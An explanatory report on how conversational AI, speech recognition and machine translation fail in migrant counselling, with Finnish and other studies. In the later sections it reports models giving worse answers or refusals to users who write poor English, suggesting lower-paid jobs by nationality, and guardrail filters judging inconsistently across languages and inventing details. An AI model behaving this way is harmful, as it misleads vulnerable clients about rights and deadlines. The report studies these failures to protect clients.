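# Conversational AI in migrant counselling and social services: how it fails and how people can oversee it

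## Migrant counselling and the ways conversational AI is used in it

Migrant counselling is the help that cities, charities and public agencies give people who have moved to a new country and have to deal with its offices, forms and rules. The client, who seeks advice, may be a worker, student, refugee, asylum seeker or benefit applicant. The adviser, who gives it, may also be called a counsellor, caseworker or service advisor. Finnish law has required municipalities to offer easily accessible guidance to all immigrants since the start of 2025, as the City of Vantaa announced in *Encounters at Vantaa's multilingual guidance service* (2024).

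Conversational AI is software that people talk or write to in ordinary language, such as a chatbot or a voice assistant. Organisations that advise migrants have begun to use it, and many clients were already using it on their own phones. In most organisations, the software answers, drafts, translates or takes notes, and an adviser checks the result or takes over the conversation. This is called a hybrid service. Its safety depends on someone noticing when the software is wrong, so it matters who sees the output and what they know.

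### What an adviser does

A client's question often reveals only part of the problem. Somebody who asks how to open a bank account may not have a residence permit yet, and the bank will refuse them without one. The adviser has to ask questions to learn that the permit is missing. *Enhancing Conversations in Migrant Counseling Services* (Truong, Lee and Sawhney, 2024) examines guidance for migrants in Finland and describes how advisers use conversation to understand, explore and resolve a concern, often consulting experts in other fields. Migrants also rely on each other, and the study treats that informal knowledge as part of the system.

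*Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding that migrants tend to group their questions by everyday topic, such as banking, transport or healthcare, and to remember details through description. Advisers think in steps, starting with the residence permit, then the bank account, then the services that depend on both. Much of an adviser's skill lies in moving between these two ways of thinking. Software that takes a question at face value addresses its topic but may miss where it falls in the sequence of steps.

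It is sometimes hard to tell what kind of problem a client has. In 2023, researchers held workshops to discuss sketches of invented clients with Espoo city staff, who worked with immigrant mothers, schools, a call centre and other services. In Trust-M's *Co-creation workshops using proto-persona* (2023), a young migrant's trouble could involve migration, adolescence and mental health at once, and each interpretation leads to a different office.

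Advisers also interpret rules. A web page can set out who qualifies for a benefit in general, but an adviser works out whether a particular client qualifies, given her permit, her date of arrival and her husband's income. The client may then need help acting on the answer. In *Navigating digital encounters*, Kirjavainen and Jalonen interviewed 15 professionals who guide migrants in Finland, 11 of whom had migrated themselves. The professionals described filling in forms with clients in systems that require a personal login, and contacting other services on clients' behalf. Some clients still came back regularly after living in Finland for a considerable time. Others wanted to talk about their struggles in Finland or at home, which can point to needs that their original question did not cover.

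The advisory service in Espoo, a city next to Helsinki, also teaches its clients. Its staff refer people to the right office, explain official terms, encourage clients to try their Finnish, and call a telephone interpreter when they and the client have no language in common. In *Hello Espoo Info encourages immigrants to learn and become independent* (2025), the City of Espoo describes a client who asked to film the appointment in order to remember at home how to fill in the form and help a spouse with it later.

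### What makes these clients vulnerable

Here, "vulnerable" describes a migrant's situation rather than their abilities. Kirjavainen and Jalonen cite earlier research according to which 40 per cent of migrants in Finland have difficulty with reading or numbers, while another 40 per cent hold higher-level qualifications. An engineer with excellent English is still in a weak position when a letter about a residence permit arrives in Finnish, and the language is only part of the difficulty.

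The second part is the unfamiliar institution. Safarov, in *Administrative literacy in the digital welfare state*, studied Russian-speaking migrants in Finland and argues that people need administrative literacy as well as digital skills. This means knowing which office handles what, where to find the form, and what the official wording means. A client without this knowledge may not realise there is anything to ask. According to *Migrants' relational experiences with the welfare state at the street level*, welfare institutions expect people to argue their own case however well they speak the language. Time does not reliably solve the problem. Hosseini, Pakpour Haji Agha and Olsson (2026), in *Experiences of Finnish Public Services*, interviewed ten Iranian women who had lived in Finland for between 5 and 28 years, and found that language, small social networks and discrimination still hindered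 them.

Wrong answers can do more harm in migrant counselling than in most customer service. A client who gets a wrong answer about a permit renewal can lose the right to work or to stay. The client may not discover the mistake until the refusal arrives, and often has only days or weeks to appeal. Asking a question also carries a risk, and the international students whom Nourian and colleagues interviewed worried about what might happen if their data affected their visa.

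Such a client also has few ways to check an answer. The official page may exist only in a language she reads poorly, her next appointment may be weeks away, and her friends may know no more than she does. Espoo's advisers point out that some newcomers distrust authorities because they have met corruption before. These newcomers may prefer a source that does not look official.

### The case for the technology

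The existing service does not reach everybody, which is a reason to try something new. Advisers told Kirjavainen and Jalonen that short appointments and long queues forced them to hurry. Video meetings did not reliably help, since part of the time went on logging in and testing the sound. A chatbot that answers routine questions would leave advisers more time for other questions.

The most obvious gap in migrant counselling is in the languages it covers. Vantaa's guidance service lists ten. In neighbouring Espoo, about a quarter of residents have a mother tongue other than Finnish or Swedish, and residents speak more than 150 languages in total, according to the City of Espoo's *Support for integration through improved digital services* (2025). No city can hire advisers for all of them. Espoo has put AI translations on its HelloEspoo.fi website, where people can read the content or listen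 to it in several languages. Trust-M's *Work Package 5* gives limited literacy as a reason for building in speech, since people who cannot use a written service can use a spoken one.

Conversational AI is also available at night. Nourian and colleagues surveyed 60 international students in the United States and interviewed 14. They found that the students used conversational AI as first aid for immediate, practical problems but still preferred people for the deeper parts of settling in. University support was scattered and often closed when problems came up.

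The claim that people fear a machine's judgement less has weaker support in this field. *Trustworthy Conversational AI Agents for Mental Health Support*, the abstract of a research talk, reports that patients often appreciate conversational AI for being accessible, affordable and non-judgmental. A migrant ashamed to ask about a debt for the third time would probably feel the same. The Finnish advisers mostly thought otherwise about their own clients. In their experience, clients trusted information more when a person gave it face to face, although two advisers saw some value in distance. However, advisers meet people who have run into difficulty, so interviews with them miss the preferences of those who manage on their own and do not book appointments.

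### The Espoo project and its proposals

Much of the research on AI in migrant counselling comes from Trust-M, a partnership between the City of Espoo and four Finnish universities: Aalto, Helsinki, Tampere and Vaasa. It began in 2022 with funding from Finland's Strategic Research Council and runs until autumn 2028, according to Trust-M's *Creating Trustworthy and Inclusive Digital Public Services for Migrants in Finland*.

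In 2026 the project presented findings that there is too much information about public services, scattered across many publishers with no shared structure, and that users have to judge which pieces are reliable, current and relevant. Aalto University's *How trust in digital public services is being built together with migrants* reports that the researchers compared the situation to a library and concluded that people need "librarians" to organise the material and guide them through it, rather than more websites. Advisers already do this work. A chatbot might do some of it if its source documents agree with one another. If they do not, it will give the client one fragment in a confident tone.

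The project's early design work focused on supporting the adviser because, according to Truong's *Navigating the Complex Landscape of Conversational AI*, chatbots handle complex cases badly and migrants get their knowledge from a network of officials and acquaintances. The researchers used walkthroughs and role-play to find where conversations break down. They then proposed a system that follows the conversation between adviser and client, suggests relevant services as they speak, and leaves the client with a record.

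In a 2024 study, Truong and colleagues propose using AI to summarise the most important points of a conversation so that adviser and client can see whether they have understood the same thing. They suggest that the two build a visual account of the situation together. They also propose using AI to pass on what advisers, outside experts and other migrants have learned from earlier cases, knowledge that otherwise goes unrecorded.

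A master's thesis of the same title, *Enhancing Conversations in Migrant Counseling Services*, developed the visual idea into a proof of concept through a series of design exercises around Espoo's advisory service. The aim was to turn a conversation into an object that people can keep, point at and use again. Whether a picture was good enough depended on what its users expected from it and intended to do with it, so the same picture might work as a reminder for the client but have too little detail for a second adviser who takes over the case. This exploratory design research gives good grounds for thinking that clients need something to take home, but it does not establish whether they then get more of their applications right. The summary also has to be correct, which is a separate problem.

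By late 2025 the City of Espoo was working on a translated website, an AI assistant for its advisers, and a chatbot that would answer clients' questions about work, housing, education, childcare or language courses in their own language, by text or speech. *Trust M -tutkimusprojekti* (City of Espoo, 2025) describes the assistant as a pilot that speeds up information searches and may include machine translation.

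### How the software works

Older chatbots follow rules that match keywords in the client's message to prewritten replies. If no keyword matches, they fail visibly, usually by asking the client to rephrase. Most current chatbots use a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces its answer word by word.

The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train it by having it predict the next word across a very large body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts badly. Further training, often with human ratings of its answers, makes it follow instructions and reply politely.

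Suppose a client asks how long she has to appeal, and the model has produced "You must appeal within". If thirty days is the common period in the texts it learned from, "30" gets a high probability, even if her decision letter gives fourteen. Unless the letter or the rule is in the text given to the model, the calculation doesn't compare the answer with either. Invented content, which many people call hallucination, is fluent output with no basis in the source or in fact, and it reads exactly like correct output.

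Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. The organisation chooses a set of documents, such as its own pages on permits and benefits, and the software splits them into passages. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages, and the service can link to the sources. The answer can still be wrong if the right passage is missing or out of date, the search doesn't find it, or the model misinterprets it.

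Speech recognition turns spoken words into text. The software splits the recording into very short segments, measures how strong the different pitches are in each, and computes which sequence of words most probably produced those sounds. It is trained on recordings paired with transcripts, so it works best with voices like those in its training material, and it tends to interpret an unclear sound as a word that is common in that position. Trust-M planned to test how well a recognition engine handles migrants' accents compared with those of the wider population. In a spoken service, the language model receives only the transcript, so if the software transcribes a question wrongly, the model will answer the incorrect version just as it would a correct one.

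### Five ways of arranging the work

The same language model can be used at very different points between client and adviser. In the most familiar arrangement, a public chatbot with handover, the client writes to the software, which passes harder cases to a person. PoBot does this for migrant domestic workers in Hong Kong. It launched in 2024, answers in English, Tagalog and Bahasa Indonesia at any hour, and covers disputes with employers, recruitment agencies and lenders. The Day After AI's *AI Chatbot 'PoBot' Expands Legal Aid for Hong Kong Migrant Domestic Workers* reports more than 1,800 interactions by April 2025, citing an officer of Migrasia, the organisation speaking for the service. This count doesn't show whether the answers were correct. If the software treats a difficult question as simple, the question may never reach the human experts.

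A service can also require a person to approve every AI-drafted answer before it goes out, a rule called prior review. For example, a client emails to ask whether she may keep working while the office considers her renewal. The software drafts a reply, and an adviser reads it, corrects it and sends it. The evidence that such suggestions improve a message concerns tone more than content, and a kinder message can still give the wrong deadline. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial with 300 volunteer supporters on a peer-support platform, in which a tool called HAILEY suggested small changes of wording and raised the empathy of the conversations by 19.6 per cent.

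Espoo's pilot assistant has a more cautious design, in which only the adviser sees the output and then speaks to the client in her own words. CAIA, an assistant for counsellors who work by email, summarises long threads and offers interpretations of the case. In its field evaluation, *CAIA in Practice* (2026), counsellors used the interpretations most, and errors in the generated text quickly undermined their trust. Clients do not use these assistants and may not know that they exist.

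Software can also interpret or take notes during a session. For example, a phone can translate between an adviser who speaks Finnish and a client who speaks Somali, but neither can judge the half of the conversation that is in a language they don't understand. Notes are easier to check, at least while the conversation is fresh. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes Aselo, helpline software that drafts a summary of the conversation for a person to review.

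Finally, the client may use a general chatbot alone, as the students in the American study did. No organisation chose the documents it draws on, no adviser sees the exchange, and the chatbot has nobody to hand the client over to. This may well be the most common arrangement among migrants. *Migrants' Perceptions of AI-Driven Chatbots in Public Services* (Hosseini, 2025) found that most respondents in Finland did not know about the public sector's chatbots or had barely used them, while many knew ChatGPT well.

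Steigerwald and colleagues divide the field differently. In mental health counselling by chat and email, they distinguish autonomous bots that talk to clients, simulated clients for trainees to practise with, and tools that work only in the counsellor's workspace. They add emerging hybrids, such as translation at the client's request and AI that joins the conversation as a visible third party.

| Arrangement | Who sees the output first | Closest approach in Steigerwald and colleagues |
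|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with handover | The client | Autonomous bot, of the type that refers cases to people |
| AI draft that a person approves | The adviser | Counsellor-facing tool |
| Assistant only the adviser sees | The adviser | Counsellor-facing tool |
| Interpreting or note-taking in a session | Client, adviser or both | Emerging hybrid forms |
| General chatbot used alone | The client | Autonomous bot, though without a counselling service behind it |

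The table has no row for simulated clients because no real client is present, but they could be useful for training. In one laboratory study that the paper cites, trainees who practised on simulated patients improved the accuracy of their case analysis by 18 per cent. Migrant advisers might practise on simulated clients who do not ask their real question at first.

The comparison only partly fits migrant counselling. Steigerwald and colleagues call autonomous bots the highest-stakes approach because the bot is temporarily responsible for the client's safety. In migrant counselling, an assistant that only the adviser sees can do comparable damage, because the adviser may pass on a wrong deadline to a client who trusts them. Steigerwald and colleagues also argue that text counselling suits AI well because the software can read everything the counsellor can. But much migrant counselling happens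 in person, where the adviser can see things the software may not, such as a letter the client has brought or the face of a client who says yes without having understood.

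## Errors in speech recognition, translation and less-supported languages

Suppose a client in Finland speaks English as a second language and has to deal with an office that works in Finnish. She tells a voice assistant, "I did not receive the letter before the ninth of May. Can I still appeal?" Suppose the time limit for appealing runs from the day she received the letter. The answer then depends on the date and the word "not".

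The assistant first detects which language the client is speaking. A speech recogniser transcribes her words in English, a translation system translates the transcript into Finnish, and a language model writes an answer from the office's pages about appeals. The assistant then translates the answer into English and reads it aloud. If the recogniser drops "not", the translation system correctly translates the wrong sentence. The language model has no other record of what she said, so it counts from a date before 9 May and replies that the time limit has passed. The client hears a clear answer in good English and may give up an appeal she could still have made. An adviser who reads the Finnish text would also miss the mistake, unless he asked her when the letter came.

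Most commercial interpreting software transcribes speech and then translates the text, although Ding (2026) notes in *Machine interpreting competitiveness* that models that translate speech directly are reaching the market.

Speech recognition can fail before transcription begins if the system misidentifies the language. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) examined the mistakes of a widely used language detector and found that it often confused an accent with a language. When it misidentified English spoken with a Dutch accent, it labelled the speech as Dutch in 82.6 per cent of cases. When it misidentified English spoken by Brazilians, it labelled the speech as Portuguese half of the time. These figures are shares of the detector's errors, not its overall error rate. A recogniser set to Dutch will try to match English sounds to Dutch words, and every later step will then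 rely on a wrong transcript.

### What word error rate leaves out

Developers usually report the quality of speech recognition as a word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number the person spoke. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 per cent. The client's first sentence has 11 words.

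| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did receive the letter before the ninth of May | "not" deleted | 1/11 = 9% | Reversed |
| I did not receive that letter before the ninth May | "the" replaced, "of" deleted | 2/11 = 18% | Intact |

She loses the appeal because of the transcript with the better score. Writing "fifth" instead of "ninth" would also give a word error rate of 9 per cent. The formula gives every word the same weight, so a supplier's low average is little evidence that the system transcribes negations, dates and names correctly.

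Speech recognisers make more errors on rare words than on common ones. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions recorded in several accents, includes a test of Whisper-tiny, the smallest version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper. The average error rate was 45.8 per cent on technical terms and 7.6 per cent on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Larger models do better, but the names of benefits, offices and villages are also rare words, and clients' questions are often about them. Deletions made up 40 per cent of the errors on grammatical words, which include "not", and losing that word can reverse the meaning of what a client said.

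### Accents and second-language speech

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, or roughly one more error for every four words, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

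As newer systems came out, the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the researchers' eight sets. In one of those two, it had started growing again with the latest releases, and in the other, even the best system for Vietnamese speakers left a gap of 10 points. Some new systems were far worse than older ones. On one set, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with a system that Meta released in 2023 than with a version of Whisper. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports took accent diversity into account. A city that updates its software could therefore make the service worse for some clients without seeing any change in the developer's published test results.

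Picking the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look larger than they are for most second-language speakers. But most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, and clients in a counselling session speak without a script. Metzger and colleagues report gaps of about 20 points for unscripted speech, even in some of the latest systems.

However, a dictation test in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found about the same error rate for messages read in a mostly South Asian accent as for the rest. There were only 25 such messages, 16 of them had a fan running in the background, and the reader deliberately mixed accents, so the result can't separate the effect of accent from that of noise. There is firmer evidence that targeted training helps. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) retrained two common recognisers with methods that give weight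 to the accents they recognise poorly. Error rates fell for most second-language accents, and larger models also did better, though one of the recognisers still performed poorly with Urdu and Indian speakers.

Extra recordings can improve speech recognition more than a bigger model does. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a study in which the large version of Whisper had an 89 per cent word error rate on Jamaican Patois. After training on Patois recordings, a smaller version reached 30 per cent, which is still nearly one error for every three words. The researchers had collected about 43 hours of speech. According to the formula they fitted to their results, doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17 per cent of its previous value. An organisation that serves one large language community could pay for such a collection, but Espoo, with more than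 150 mother tongues, could not do so for each of them.

These figures are for English and Patois and don't include a rate for Finnish spoken by Somali speakers, which is closer to what Trust-M planned to measure in Espoo.

### Words that nobody said

People hesitate more when they speak a second language. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research in which learners used fillers such as "um" at more than twice the rate of native speakers. Leaving an "um" out of the transcript does no harm, but the pause around it is a bigger risk because some recognisers insert text where there is only silence.

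*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made this widely known, though the rates it reports are now out of date. The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 people in the United States through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented content tended to differ from one run to the next, they looked for passages where the two transcripts disagreed and were longer than what the person had said, and then checked these by hand.

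Invented phrases or sentences appeared in 1.4 per cent of the transcripts. Of these, 38 per cent contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or health conditions, or a false claim to authority. One speaker mentioned being cared for by three men. The transcript gave the men names and jobs and described the speaker as someone who could "command the inmates". Other transcripts ended by thanking viewers for watching. The rate of invention was 1.7 per cent for people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for people without it. Invented text was also more common in recordings with longer silences.

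Koenecke and colleagues suggested that non-native speakers might be at risk for the same reason. Their data could not settle this because the estimated effect of having English as a first language was far too imprecise. When they repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused problems still did. They found no comparable invented text from the products of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the competitors because the recordings were selected from those on which Whisper had failed.

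Newer tests contradict the conclusion. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark invented words in the output of seven speech recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. All seven invented text, in 21 to 44 per cent of the recordings. The team had picked difficult passages from company conference calls, where the recognisers disagreed most, so an ordinary service should see much lower rates. Even transcripts with a word error rate of about 6 per cent contained inventions, and for six of the seven recognisers a language model rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severe distortions of meaning. The most common inventions were short, polite and plausible, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yes". In a counselling session, an invented "yes" after the question "Do you have a residence permit?" could misdirect the rest of the conversation.

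Speech recognisers from other developers also write words that nobody said. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files containing only noise, and they produced text for 25 to 35 per cent of the files. The figure was 4.5 per cent for a system trained to detect how uncertain the signal was.

Whisper remains in wide use because it covers 99 languages. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, compares it with a more accurate Nvidia model that covers 25, all but two of them European, so the Nvidia model is unsuitable for many migrants. In Zolkepli's test, a recent version of Whisper wrote words on 61.9 per cent of 42 recordings of an empty room. A version that other developers had retrained to write nothing during silence wrote words on only 16.7 per cent, but it recovered just 41 per cent of short spoken phrases, compared with 70 per cent for the original. Leaving out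 a client's answer can be as bad as inventing one. Zolkepli got better results by training the model to leave out phrases when nobody speaks and to write down the same phrases when somebody does. This model wrote words on 2.4 per cent of the empty-room recordings and recovered 83 per cent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words on about half of the recordings of everyday sounds without a voice.

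Automatic detection of invented text is not good enough to replace a person. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on a version of Whisper found 58.5 per cent of the transcripts containing invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) warns that undetected inventions can cause a series of further failures when they pass to the next piece of software. The same risk applies to AI notes of counselling sessions, which nobody can check against the audio once the recording is gone.

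### Translation errors in asylum cases

The best-known reports of translation failures come from a 2023 Thomson Reuters Foundation story, carried by TRT World and Taipei Times. It described asylum applications to the United States in which software had turned names into months of the year, mixed up pronouns and got time frames wrong. The main source was Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. One of its translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan cases he had worked on. This can't serve as a general error rate, because it is one person's estimate and people call the organisation when something has gone wrong.

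Errors in names and pronouns matter in an asylum case because officials compare a person's statements with each other and with documents. If "I" becomes "we", an account of what happened to one woman becomes an account of what happened to a group. The Lowy Institute mentions an Afghan woman whose claim failed after an automated system made this change. Similarly, if a first name comes out as "April", an official may ask about a second identity or an extra date.

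A Brazilian man whom the reporters called Carlos could not read and spoke only Portuguese. In immigration detention in California, he dictated his application into a tablet, and an app translated it. According to Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked on the case, the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and sentences that were the wrong way round. Zuza believes the first attempts to get him released failed because of these errors. Nobody caught them in time because Carlos could not check the English, and a court official with only the English form could not know what he had said. The translation dates from 2020 or earlier, before today's language models, but a client who cannot read English still cannot check the form.

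Better software may even make errors harder to notice, because a fluent sentence gives the reader no sign that something is wrong. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* reports on a non-profit that translated 119 encyclopedia articles with AI. Reviewers changed 27 per cent of the text before publication, and 5 to 6 per cent of the errors altered the meaning. The article also quotes a medical translator who found the symbol for "micro" translated as "milli" in a sentence that otherwise read well, which makes a dose a thousand times too high. These reviewers knew both languages, but a client who knows only one of them can judge only whether the text sounds right.

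### Current tests of AI interpreting

Interpreting also requires keeping up with live speech, and software has quickly improved at some interpreting tasks. In February 2026, Ding compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, working from English into Chinese. On a prepared speech by a former British prime minister, the best system conveyed the meaning about as well as the upper range of the human group. On an unscripted interview, no system came near the stronger interpreters. The people tended to omit minor points but remain coherent, while the systems distorted meanings or failed to track what the speaker was referring to.

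Counselling is much more like the interview than the speech. It may be even harder than the interview, because both recordings had native speakers with standard accents, and the test covered only one direction between two very well-supported languages.

Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, tested a machine interpreter in a setting closer to a public service. They staged mock court hearings in English and Romanian and scored the system with a method that deducts more for serious errors than for slight ones. Accuracy into Romanian was 93.6 per cent when the system translated while the person was speaking, and 91.1 per cent when it waited for a pause. From Romanian into English, accuracy was 87.6 per cent. For comparison, they cite a different study, with different speeches, in which professional conference interpreters scored about 98 per cent.

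The system made serious errors despite scoring near 90. It turned the judge's instruction that the evidence must satisfy the court into evidence that "pleases you". It left out the question "Where had you been earlier that day?" and reduced a question about whether the witness had children to the single word "Children". Omissions were most frequent from Romanian into English, the direction that would carry a Romanian-speaking client's words in a counselling session.

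Automatic quality scores can miss such errors. The distorted instruction scored 81 on a common scale of similarity in meaning, although a Romanian listener could not have worked out the legal test from it. An organisation buying an interpreting system should therefore ask for scored examples in its own languages, in both directions, rather than a single average.

Braun and Singureanu also summarise a World Health Organization evaluation that tested machine interpreting among the organization's six official languages, using recordings from a 2024 assembly. Only 1 of 90 segments reached the pass mark, and the average score was 46 per cent. The systems had trouble with numbers, technical terms, proper names and speakers who switched languages. The evaluation is older than Ding's and its pass mark was demanding, so it is better evidence of which details go wrong than of how well current products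 perform.

### The same question in English and Farsi

Even when the transcript and the translation are correct, the answer may depend on the language of the question. In an early test reported in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024) asked ChatGPT in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get in Canada. The English answer included 91 per cent of the 11 recommended vaccines, the Arabic one 45 per cent and the Thai one 9 per cent. The answers in Somali, Tamil, Igbo and Gujarati included none, and the Igbo one drifted to children's books and birth control. The model was GPT-3.5, now long outdated, and a single question isn't enough to rank languages. But the test shows how incomplete an answer can be without containing anything false. A parent who read the Thai answer would have had no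 sign that ten vaccines were missing.

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used later models and questions much closer to migrant counselling. Roya Pakzad wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot or that officials might use to prepare an interview. Each question had an English version and an identical Farsi version that a person had checked. Three models answered all 60 versions, and one of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe and in line with the project's policy). The policy covered accuracy and practical usefulness as well as safety.

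The test also covered guardrails, automatic filters that check a chatbot's answer against a written policy before the user sees it. Three filters checked every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. Only the policy's language changed, so each filter should have reached the same verdict both times.

| Model that answered | Human score, English | Human score, Farsi | FlowJudge changed its verdict | Glider changed its verdict | GPT-5-nano changed its verdict |
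|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 0 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 2 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 1 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

For FlowJudge and Glider, a changed verdict means a shift of at least two points on a five-point scale. For GPT-5-nano, which only passes or fails an answer, it means a switch between pass and fail, with results averaged over three runs.

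All three models did worse in Farsi, by 0.2 to 0.55 points. With 30 questions and one person scoring, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but they all point the same way. The filters are more worrying. Glider's verdict changed on at least a third of the answers when only the language of the rulebook changed. FlowJudge's verdicts look consistent in the table, but the researchers attribute this to leniency. It scored Mistral's Farsi answers 1.18 points higher than the human did, and the English ones only 0.43 higher, so it was most lenient with the worst answers.

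In one question, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days were left to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. The models gave periods of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers did not always agree. FlowJudge, the safety check, rated an answer as factual and fully compliant, although it could not look up Italian law. Wrong deadlines occur in every language, but here two people who asked the same chatbot in different languages could have received different deadlines, and the safety check would not have stopped either answer.

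The filters' assessments also contained invented details. One Glider assessment criticised an answer for misrepresenting names that did not appear in it, and another treated a user as Syrian when the question gave no nationality. Such mistakes were more frequent when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. A filter added to protect speakers of less-supported languages may therefore work least well in those languages.

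### Answers for people who write as non-native speakers

Many clients write in English instead of their own language, as the students in the American study of conversational AI often have to. This can also lead to worse answers. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected more than 12,000 annotations from 124 people and found that models gave non-native speakers worse answers more often. The gap grew when the model inferred, or the prompt stated, that the writer was not a native speaker. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that models answered less accurately, or refused to answer, when the user appeared to have little education or weak English. In some cases, the same model gave other users the correct answer.

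Those models are old now. In a larger recent study, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to find out which features of a person's English affect the quality of a model's answers. They took real requests written in Chinese and had a language model translate each into several English versions, from very poor to excellent. They rated every version from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. Then 34 freely downloadable models answered a sample of 5,000 versions, and another language model scored the answers on a five-point scale.

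Each additional point on one of the writing features that mattered went with an answer that was 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Answers from a model ten times the size were about 0.21 points better, so a client who writes poorly in several of these respects may get answers like those of a much weaker model. Spelling and punctuation, along with content, had some of the largest effects. Grammar mattered less, and in one analysis better grammar went with slightly worse answers.

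The study's design limits what this means for counselling. The requests were all writing tasks, such as drafting a message or summarising a text, and did not ask about permits or benefits. The low-content versions were also deliberately vaguer, so part of the effect may come from missing information rather than language. Clients who struggle with English often leave out the detail that decides their case, but an adviser can ask for it. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the chatbot's first answer, and some of the loss might disappear if the chatbot asked a question before replying.

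A client's background can affect an answer even when the language doesn't change. Nejadgholi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that they were newcomers to Canada with five years of work experience, and varied only the country of origin. It suggested jobs with an average median salary of 46,000 dollars for people from the Philippines, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mexico and Venezuela, and 66,000 dollars for people from five wealthy countries, including France and the United States. It suggested "administrative assistant" for all five countries in the first group and for none in the second. A client who sees only their own list couldn't notice this difference.

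### Reading back, back-translation and human interpreters

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to read its record of the question back to the client in her own language before answering, so that she can correct it. In the example from the start of this section, "You received the letter before the ninth of May, is that right?" would give her a chance to notice the missing "not". An open question such as "On what day did the letter reach you?" is safer, because people who are unsure of the language or of the official often just say yes. It also asks for a date that her original sentence didn't give, since a letter that did not come before the ninth may have come later or not at all.

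When the assistant reads back what a client said, it has to do so aloud for clients such as Carlos who cannot read. If it repeats the English transcript, the client can correct speech recognition errors but cannot catch errors in the Finnish translation, which is produced afterwards and which the client never hears.

Back-translation is meant to address this second problem. The software translates the Finnish text back into English, and the client compares the result with what she said. In the mock court hearing, when the researchers translated the Romanian version of the judge's instruction back into English, the error "the evidence pleases you" was easy to see. Two other errors they had marked did not show in the English, because both came back as the correct word. The system had used a Romanian word for "property" that suggests land or ownership rights rather than belongings, and it had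 addressed the court with the informal, singular "you". Back-translation can also introduce a new error into a sentence that was translated correctly. A strange result is still a good reason to stop and rephrase, but the translation may be wrong even when the result looks normal, so a normal result is only weak evidence that it is correct.

Names, dates and amounts deserve a separate check because they often go wrong and much depends on them. If the client has a document showing their name, such as a permit, an adviser can copy the name from it instead of relying on speech recognition. The software can then leave the name untranslated, which would have prevented the errors that turned people's names into months. For a date, the client can point to a calendar or the letter. Written dates should spell out the month, because 9/5 means May to some readers and September to others.

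For some matters, a service should not rely on these checks at all. The World Health Organization's evaluation recommended using machine interpreting only internally, among staff who were fluent in the languages present and could hear the mistakes. A migrant counselling service uses it because nobody in the room speaks both languages, so nobody can hear the mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to require a human interpreter whenever an error could cause the client to lose a right, as in an account of persecution, an appeal or a form that the client has to sign.

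Human interpreting also fails. Shehadeh (2026) spoke to two immigration practitioners, an interpreter and a professional body about asylum cases in the United Kingdom, and argues that the system treats the interpreted record as accurate but cannot reliably make it so. Working conditions are part of the reason. In Truthout's *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, telephone interpreters in the United States describe having as little as 15 seconds between calls, on a schedule set by software, and making mistakes by the end of the day. Their employer says that operations have since returned to normal. Interpreters need breaks and some information about the case beforehand, and names and dates need to be read back whether a person or a machine interprets them.

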